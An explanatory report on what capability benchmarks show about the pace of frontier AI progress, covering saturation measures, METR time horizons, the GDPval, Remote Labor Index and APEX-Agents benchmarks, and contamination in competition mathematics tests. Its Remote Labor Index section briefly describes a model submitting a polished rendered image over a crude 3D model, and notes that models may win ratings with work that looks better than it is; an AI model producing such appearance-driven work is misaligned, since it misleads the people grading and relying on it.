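# What capability benchmarks show about the pace of frontier AI progress

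## What a claim about the pace of AI progress has to specify

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and people who want to know whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up tend to look at those scores first.

A new model can score much higher than the last one on benchmarks yet seem hardly different to the person using it, and both observations can be correct. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a newsletter article from early 2025, describes such a case. Everyday users still met chatbots that could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry", while the best score on a very hard set of mathematics problems had risen from 2% to 25% within months. Few people do research mathematics or graduate-level science, so few were in a position to notice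 the improvement. The article's author had written in mid-2024 that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4, but withdrew that judgment once the new scores came in.

Neither observation is enough to determine how fast AI is progressing. Pace is the change in frontier capability per unit of time on a given scale, and a claim about pace has to specify each part of that definition.

### The basic terms

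*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the parts of a test. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader marks the result. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, another model working from a rubric, or a human expert. The harness is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory during the test and sets the number of attempts. The score is usually the share of tasks passed, which depends a good deal on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 75% of them will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and on all three about 42% of the time.

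A benchmark score depends on the harness and the grader as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes to these problems, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. A plot of the two scores over time would show a 53-point gain even though the model had not changed.

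The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date, and frontier models are the ones at or near it. Since September 2024, these have increasingly been reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first available to the public. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model may spend on a task before it answers. More effort tends to raise both the score and the cost, so scores at different settings are hard to compare.

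A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check, such as writing code that has tests or solving a problem with a numerical answer. These tasks are the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning and the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks may overrepresent the work at which models are improving fastest. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises scores without a matching gain in ability.

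Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for it: the top scores are statistically alike, and they lie close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but well short of the ceiling, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull the scores apart again. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Calling that ratio *R*, they compute

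saturation index = exp(−*R*²),

which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. By this measure nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied showed saturation.

That share depends on how the index estimates noise. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions *n* grows, and Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* in place of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is about 0.84 (high saturation) with √*n* and about 0.03 (low saturation) with *n*. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to *n* for all their benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a cluster of models at 40% can look as saturated as a cluster at 95%. Their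 finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the exact share.

### Four things people call progress

"Progress" may mean higher scores, greater capability, more useful work or perceived novelty. These usually rise together over several years, but often do not over the few months between two models. Most claims about pace concern those shorter periods.

Higher benchmark scores are the easiest kind of progress to observe. Capability is what a model can do across a whole class of problems, and a benchmark contains only a sample of them. The US standards agency NIST treats this as a statistical distinction in its report AI 800-3. According to Future Ethics' summary, evaluators tend to conflate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with "generalized accuracy", which extends beyond them. Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, raises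 the first more than the second. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts that critics accused Meta in 2025 of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model for a leaderboard and perhaps training on test data, which Meta disputed.

Capability can also rise while scores barely move. According to Anthropic, Qodo, a startup that makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave a model only one attempt at each coding problem, while the new model's gains were in longer and more complex work. Qodo saw the gains after it built a new set of tests. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a reason to tell this story, but the problem is general, because a test made of short tasks can't measure improvement on long ones.

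How much useful work a model can do depends on its reliability, its price and what happens to its output afterwards. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because real jobs chain such tasks together. At that rate, three tasks in a row would all succeed one time in eight. "Essentially useless" is too strong when a person can quickly check the result and try again. It is about right when errors are hard to spot, and a large gain in capability may then add little useful work until the success rate is much higher.

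Perceived novelty is how new or different a model seems to the people who use or read about it. Opus 4.5 had not impressed Qodo, but the programmer Simon Willison considered it a turning point. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) explains that earlier models needed correcting so often that they did not clearly save time, whereas Opus 4.5 generally got things right. A year later, he was doing more useful work than ever with Claude Fable 5.2, but could not decide whether it was another turning point or just an incremental improvement.

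### Five questions for any claim of slowing or speeding up

A claim about the pace of AI progress has to specify which capability it covers, because measures of different capabilities can give different results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress from 2023 onward. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general index, a measure of software tasks and an index of mathematics. The fourth, based on a set of coding problems called WeirdML V2 that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Someone with only one of these measures could have reported either result in good faith. The choice of domains also affects what broad benchmarks measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 professional tasks that deliberately leaves out government and real estate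 in favour of fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect frontier models to matter most. It should therefore be a better guide to AI's economic value in those fields than in the average job.

A claim about the pace of progress has to specify the scale it uses. Most scores are the percentage of a varied set of tasks that a model gets right, and equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required. Each benchmark also covers a limited range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, so two models of very different ability can both get nearly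 everything right. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine many benchmarks to try to get around this.

A claim about the pace of AI progress has to specify the period used for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model is predicted to complete successfully half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was about 37% faster than in 2024 and about 56% faster than the historical rate. A one-off event can also make the comparison period unusual. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of two technologies,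 base models and reasoning, and argues that new technologies often improve fastest just after their introduction. If that is right, a period that begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, is an unusually fast baseline for judging the next one.

A claim about the pace of progress has to specify whether it covers public or unreleased models, because the two can give different pictures. The regular series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and METR measures some of them late or skips them, so a cluster of late measurements can look like a pause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly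 twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR's benchmark trend is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and does not directly give the pace of the public frontier.

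A claim about the pace of progress has to specify the cost per task, because a developer can often get a higher score by spending more to let the model compute for longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that scores improved more slowly when spending on each benchmark run stayed under a fixed limit. The difference was large on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and considerably smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and on the AIME mathematics competition. Scores without a limit are better for judging what AI can do at any price, but progress under a limit is more relevant to someone deciding what to use at work.

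### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Slower than before" means that the recent pace of progress, measured on a given scale, is lower than the pace in an earlier period. "Slower than forecast" means that it is lower than the pace someone forecast. "Not accelerating" means that it is no higher than the earlier pace, so steady progress fits the description. "Still below human level" compares current performance with a human baseline and doesn't describe pace.

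Greenblatt's figures show that progress can be slower than a forecast but faster than before. There were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, under which the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. It did not, but it was doubling faster than in earlier years. Forecasts can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the horizon would grow from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. A missed forecast is evidence about the forecaster's assumptions as well as the models, and it cannot show a slowdown unless the earlier rate is also known.

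Progress can be steady without accelerating, but people also take "not accelerating" to mean "slowing". On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted Epoch AI's data best, which means steady gains. Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months since 2019. If that continued unchanged, progress would not accelerate on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, but it would on a linear scale, because each doubling would add more hours than the one before.

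A claim about pace has to distinguish how far models fall short of humans from how quickly they are improving, and this distinction perhaps causes the most trouble. A model can be worse than people at a task and still be improving at it quickly. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people keep mistaking such shortfalls for slow progress, and cites a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments on which models' ratings have moved steadily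 closer to experts' for three years. Todd extrapolates that models will match experts in the first half of 2028, though the trend may not hold.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) turns this kind of wording into a measurement. It measures progress by benchmark scores and fits a trend line to each company's past scores. The threshold is met if a model has caused progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The factor of five and the use of benchmark scores are both open to dispute, but they make the threshold definite.

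"Frontier AI is slowing down" can have the same treatment:

> On METR's software tasks, the 50% time horizon of the best publicly released model took longer to double during 2026 than during 2024 and 2025. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort, with no limit on cost per task.

An equal or shorter doubling time would refute this claim. Often, though, the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish the two periods, which leaves the claim unresolved and does not show that the pace stayed the same. The measurements themselves could also be inadequate. Globaia notes that METR flagged its measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. METR has since added much longer tasks, but a fair comparison would need results for the older models measured in the same way.

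The checks on such a claim have a natural order, because a mistake in an early one spoils everything after it:

1. Confirm that the scores are comparable, with the same tasks, grader, harness and reasoning effort, and look for contamination.
2. Ask whether the differences between scores are larger than chance would produce.
3. Check that the benchmark is not saturated and that equal distances on its scale mean roughly equal gains.
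4. Estimate the rate in both periods, and see whether a change of pace predicts the data better than a steady trend does.
5. Find out whether the result holds for other capabilities, at a fixed cost and in actual work.

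## How benchmarks of professional tasks are built and scored

How people choose, write and grade the tasks determines whether two scores on professional work are comparable. Work such as a sales forecast or a floor plan is hard to verify, because many versions would be acceptable and experts disagree about which is best. Benchmark developers have handled this in different ways, with very different results. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 71% on one benchmark of professional work and 2.5% on another.

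### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to test models on a broad range of paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose about five predominantly digital occupations, those with the largest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

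GDPval identified digital occupations using O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. Up to 40% of the work in a qualifying occupation may therefore be non-digital, and GDPval excludes such work by design.

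OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 on average. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards that the model must find online.

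The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. An OpenAI model screened each task for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements, a specialist checked that it was typical of the occupation and that a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer worked with the task's writer on revisions. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. OpenAI publicly released 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the published scores come from this subset.

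The writers also reported how long each task had taken, and reviewers corrected the times. GDPval's headline average is seven hours, close to the 404 minutes that Patwardhan and colleagues use to estimate costs. Their summary tables give higher averages, 9.5 hours for the public subset and 8.6 for the full set. The medians are five and four hours respectively, or about half a day's work, because a few very long tasks (the longest took 605 hours) raise the averages.

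### The first results

Experts from the relevant occupation graded the work by reading the request and the reference files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

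Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in September 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables better than the professional's (a win) or as good (a tie). Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts that figure. The 47.6% figure is safer to cite because it is exact and consistent with their statement that models were approaching parity.

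GDPval reports that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly. Its cost analysis lists win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, a gain of 26.5 points in the 15 months from May 2024 to August 2025. These figures are weak evidence of a linear trend because the four models cover only three release dates, with o3 and o4-mini released on the same day.

Presentation had a large effect on the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and beat the other models on every type of file except plain text. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and on following instructions, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. OpenAI's researchers reduced these errors with a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. Black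 squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

The new prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, more than the 3.8 points separating GPT-5 from o3. More reasoning effort also helped both models. Differences between companies' models are harder still to interpret, because OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's web app but ran its own models with a separate set of tools.

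### How far graders agree

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. For two graders' scores *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|).

Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is fairly modest. Chance agreement also depends on how often the model wins. If a weak model loses seven comparisons in eight, two graders who picked at random with those odds would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the least capable models, partly for this reason and partly because their work was easier to tell from a professional's.

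Disagreement among graders tends to pull win rates towards 50%. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and all graders miss it equally often. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time, and a model whose work was always better would win only 82% of comparisons. These assumptions are too simple, because they imply that a model whose work was always worse would still win 18%, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Graders probably make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large. Still, adding more comparisons doesn't remove the effect of these random errors, so a win rate of 80% may be closer to the practical ceiling than it looks.

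Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own work. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

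### Later scores and who graded them

The top GDPval score was 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's comparison of three benchmarks. Experts graded the deliverables, but OpenAI did not state how many judged each one. The top score rose by 26 points between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out four months apart. Before that, OpenAI's models had taken 15 months to improve by about as much. Some of the difference may come from the harness and from the extra computation that the Pro version uses.

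GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between them is three points if ties count as wins and ten if they don't count. Counting ties as wins also raises the score that represents parity above 50%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% of comparisons and score 57% on wins plus ties. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore further below parity than it appears, unless it had almost no ties.

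More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts the 220 public tasks in the same harness, with up to 250 turns per task. An AI judge then compares one model's submission with another's, with no human grading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 share the judging. A statistical model converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

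In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A ten-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be different. The 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model corresponds to winning about 82% of the time.

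These ratings cannot be converted into a share of tasks on which models match professionals, because the comparisons contain no human work. They also cannot be compared across versions of the test, because they depend on the judges and the reference model. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis's ratings with 1890, higher than the best model in November. The lower rating in November does not mean that the frontier went backwards, since at least one of the current judges, Claude Opus 5, did not exist in June.

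### What a win rate against one expert measures

A human-graded win rate estimates how often an expert would prefer a model's finished work to one professional's on an already specified task. If that professional did an unusually good or bad job, the result for the task shifts accordingly. Brand and Burnham point out that some tasks may also leave little room to improve on a competent human answer, which is another reason the highest attainable win rate is unknown.

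Working out what the task is can be a large part of a job, but GDPval's prompts supply the necessary context. OpenAI's researchers tested shorter prompts, cut to 42% of their original length on average, that left out details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled especially to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes conversation with clients and colleagues, proprietary software, personal data and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge.

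A win rate also counts every loss equally. To see how bad GPT-5's losses were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate them. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, the new experts thought the model's work was better after all. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up a little under 2% of its output. Failures this rare hardly affect the win rate, but a firm that gave the model thousands of such tasks would see them regularly.

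Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a given win rate would save. In the simplest case, an expert has the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its output, *w* its win rate and *H* the time the expert would need without it. On average the expert needed 404 minutes and a review took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the expert, which is 4 or 5 minutes a task. With a win rate of 39% the total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times faster than when working alone. GPT-4o, with its much lower win rate, would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still have to check the work.

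These estimates are too pessimistic in some ways, because experts would get quicker at reviewing and could often repair a draft instead of starting again, but they are also too optimistic because they leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. The win rate alone is a poor guide to how much labour a model saves.

The score is an average over a few self-contained tasks, so a score above 50% does not mean that AI has automated an occupation. A model could reach it by doing very well on some parts of a job and failing at others every time. The public subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that OpenAI counted, or 14%. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores on such benchmarks would change how people do these jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Brand and Burnham compare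 this with the effect coding agents have had on software engineering.

GDPval may also become easier over time. By Brand and Burnham's count, over half of the tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% are written as if a date now past were still in the future. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is simpler now that the events have happened. However, two tasks already rely on web pages that no longer load. Both problems are small so far, but they could eventually change scores even if the models stay the same.

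### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests models on projects that clients had already paid for. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork and span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* estimates that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered.

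The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project. Self-reported hours may be wrong, but Brand and Burnham note that they correlate well with what clients paid. The developers chose projects whose results people can grade by looking or listening, so the set contains a lot of multimedia work. Only ten projects are public, so contamination is less of a worry than with the other two benchmarks.

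Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released. Those first runs probably understated what models could do, since each run was limited to an hour and the agents had little of the relevant software. After the developers improved the setup, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

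The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The two percentages are consistent with 35 successes out of 218 projects at first and 38 out of 240 in the end.

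Part of the rise since October 2025 came from a better harness. Agents now have up to 24 hours for each project, a powerful graphics processor when they need one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The published rates do not separate the effect of these changes from the effect of better models, so the sixfold increase from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved.

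The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. It built a judge that opens the files and inspects them, and calibrated it on four earlier systems, for which humans had found a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems (used for calibration) | 3.3% | about 3% |
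| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. When asked for a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, it submitted an attractive one made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the crudeness, and current AI judges are bad at that.

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it would be good enough for choosing between them, but it would have greatly overstated the pace of progress. Human evaluators found that the rate had at least roughly doubled between the earlier systems and the two newer models, whereas the AI judge's scores would have shown a rise of five or six times. Other benchmarks with AI judges could have the same problem. GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so it doesn't measure absolute levels, but a model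 could still gain rating points by producing work that looks better than it is.

### Grading against a rubric

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, scores work against a checklist rather than a human deliverable. Its 480 tasks cover the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and take experts about two hours on average. In one, the model must determine whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The model has no web access but receives a simulated office file system, which includes material on other clients and projects. It has to find the relevant documents itself, which is more realistic than GDPval's setup.

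About 90% of the tasks require a text answer. An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric, a list of facts a correct answer must contain or requirements it must meet. This is simpler than deciding which of two slide decks is better, so Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable here. But an answer can only earn credit for things the rubric's writers thought of. The professionals who wrote the tasks revised them with AI's help to make them harder for models, so the tasks may not be typical of the three professions.

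In February 2026, a month after Mercor published the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness lowered models' scores. It offers 79 tools that a model has to manage for itself, many of which only wrap Python libraries that models already know how to use. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, APEX-Agents-AA, with 452 of the tasks and a different harness, so scores from the two versions should not go on the same trend line.

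The rule for combining rubric items can matter as much as the items. In APEX-Agents-AA, an attempt passes only if it satisfies every item, with no partial credit. This rule can be strict when rubrics are long. For example, the rubrics in a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, have a median of 55 criteria. A model that met each criterion independently 98% of the time would satisfy all 55 on about 33% of tasks, and one that did so 99% of the time would satisfy them all on about 58%. Real criteria are not independent, so the actual numbers would differ, but a tiny improvement on individual criteria can still raise the score a lot.

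Artificial Analysis changed the headline measure of that legal benchmark from the share of criteria met to the share of tasks with every criterion met. It also began to give no credit for work that contained a significant hallucination (a false statement about the case documents), because lawyers in Harvey's studies had cited hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one response to another. The new measure is probably closer to what a law firm cares about, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

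### Why the same models get such different scores

The table sets out the three designs as Brand and Burnham describe them.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Origin | Written by professionals | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals, then made harder |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
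| Grading | Experts compare with human work | Evaluators compare with human work | AI judge applies a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% (wins plus ties) | 4% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. Most of this gap must come from the tasks and the software that the model had for doing them, because the scoring rule cannot explain it. Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's, and both scores in the table count a tie as a success.

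Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI scores to the length of the projects and to models' weakness at multimedia work. Later evidence favours the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on RLI projects that had taken humans longer. Models may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, but they still cannot do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. On GDPval, however, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Task length is therefore a useful measure of difficulty for some kinds of work, such as software, but not for all.

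These differences in level also affect when progress appears to happen, with the largest jump in late 2025 on GDPval and in mid-2026 on the RLI. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the top GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74%, while the best RLI score rose from 2.5% to about 4%. Over the next five months, the best RLI score rose to 15.8%, while GDPval had much less room left to rise.

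## How competition mathematics is used to test models

Mathematics is easier to grade than most professional work because many problems have a single right answer that a computer can check. But a solver can get the right answer without being able to prove it. In early 2025, leading models matched the best students on contests that require only answers, but most scored almost nothing on a contest that requires proofs.

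### Answers and proofs

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high school students. It has two papers a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a short program can grade them. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by someone who helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, says the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones. The hard part is calculating correctly in the 12 minutes available for each problem. Its author also found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative problems that have numerical answers.

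The best AIME contestants go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires proofs. It has six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Graders give partial credit for significant progress. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for contestants under 20, has the same format. Undergraduates in the Putnam competition get 12 proof problems every December. These contests test whether a solver can build a complete argument, but experts have to read every solution.

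Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. Contestants had to find, with proof, all positive integers *k* for which

(C(*n*,0)ᵏ + C(*n*,1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*,*n*)ᵏ) / (*n* + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*.

Small cases quickly suggest the answer. For *n* = 1, the expression is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for every *k*. For *n* = 2, it is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3. The remainder when 2ᵏ is divided by 3 is 1 if *k* is even and 2 if *k* is odd, so the expression is an integer only for even *k*. For *n* = 3, it is (1 + 3ᵏ)/2, which is always an integer. For *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, it is (1 + 16 + 36 + 16 + 1)/5 = 14, and other even values of *k* also work. The obvious guess, "all even *k*", is correct. In an AIME version of the problem, the task might be to count such *k* below 100, and the guess would earn full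 marks with the answer 49.

The calculation for *n* = 2 proves that odd values of *k* fail, but nothing above proves that even values work for *n* = 5 and above, which is nearly all of the difficulty. For *k* = 2 the expression is a Catalan number, which is always whole, but the other even values need a further argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem to 11 reasoning models, and none averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for ending with a single boxed answer.

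### Testing models on new contests

Contest problems appear online soon after the contest, so any model trained later may have seen them. MathArena, a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, avoids this by testing models within a few hours or days of each contest. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Each model normally tries every problem four times, and its score is the average. A program marks numerical answers, and two human judges independently mark each proof.

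Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One year's problems may be harder than another's, so they used human contestants' scores as a reference. Without contamination, a model should place at about the same human percentile in both years. Many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 percentile predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. The method assumes that the contestants were about equally strong in both years. A change in their strength could account for a small shift, but it would affect every model, so it can't explain why QwQ-Preview-32B was so far above the rest.

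The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a student-run tournament that is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. Even new contests can overlap with training data. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, and one of 30 from HMMT, closely resembled problems already online. Most of these were easy and made little difference to the results.

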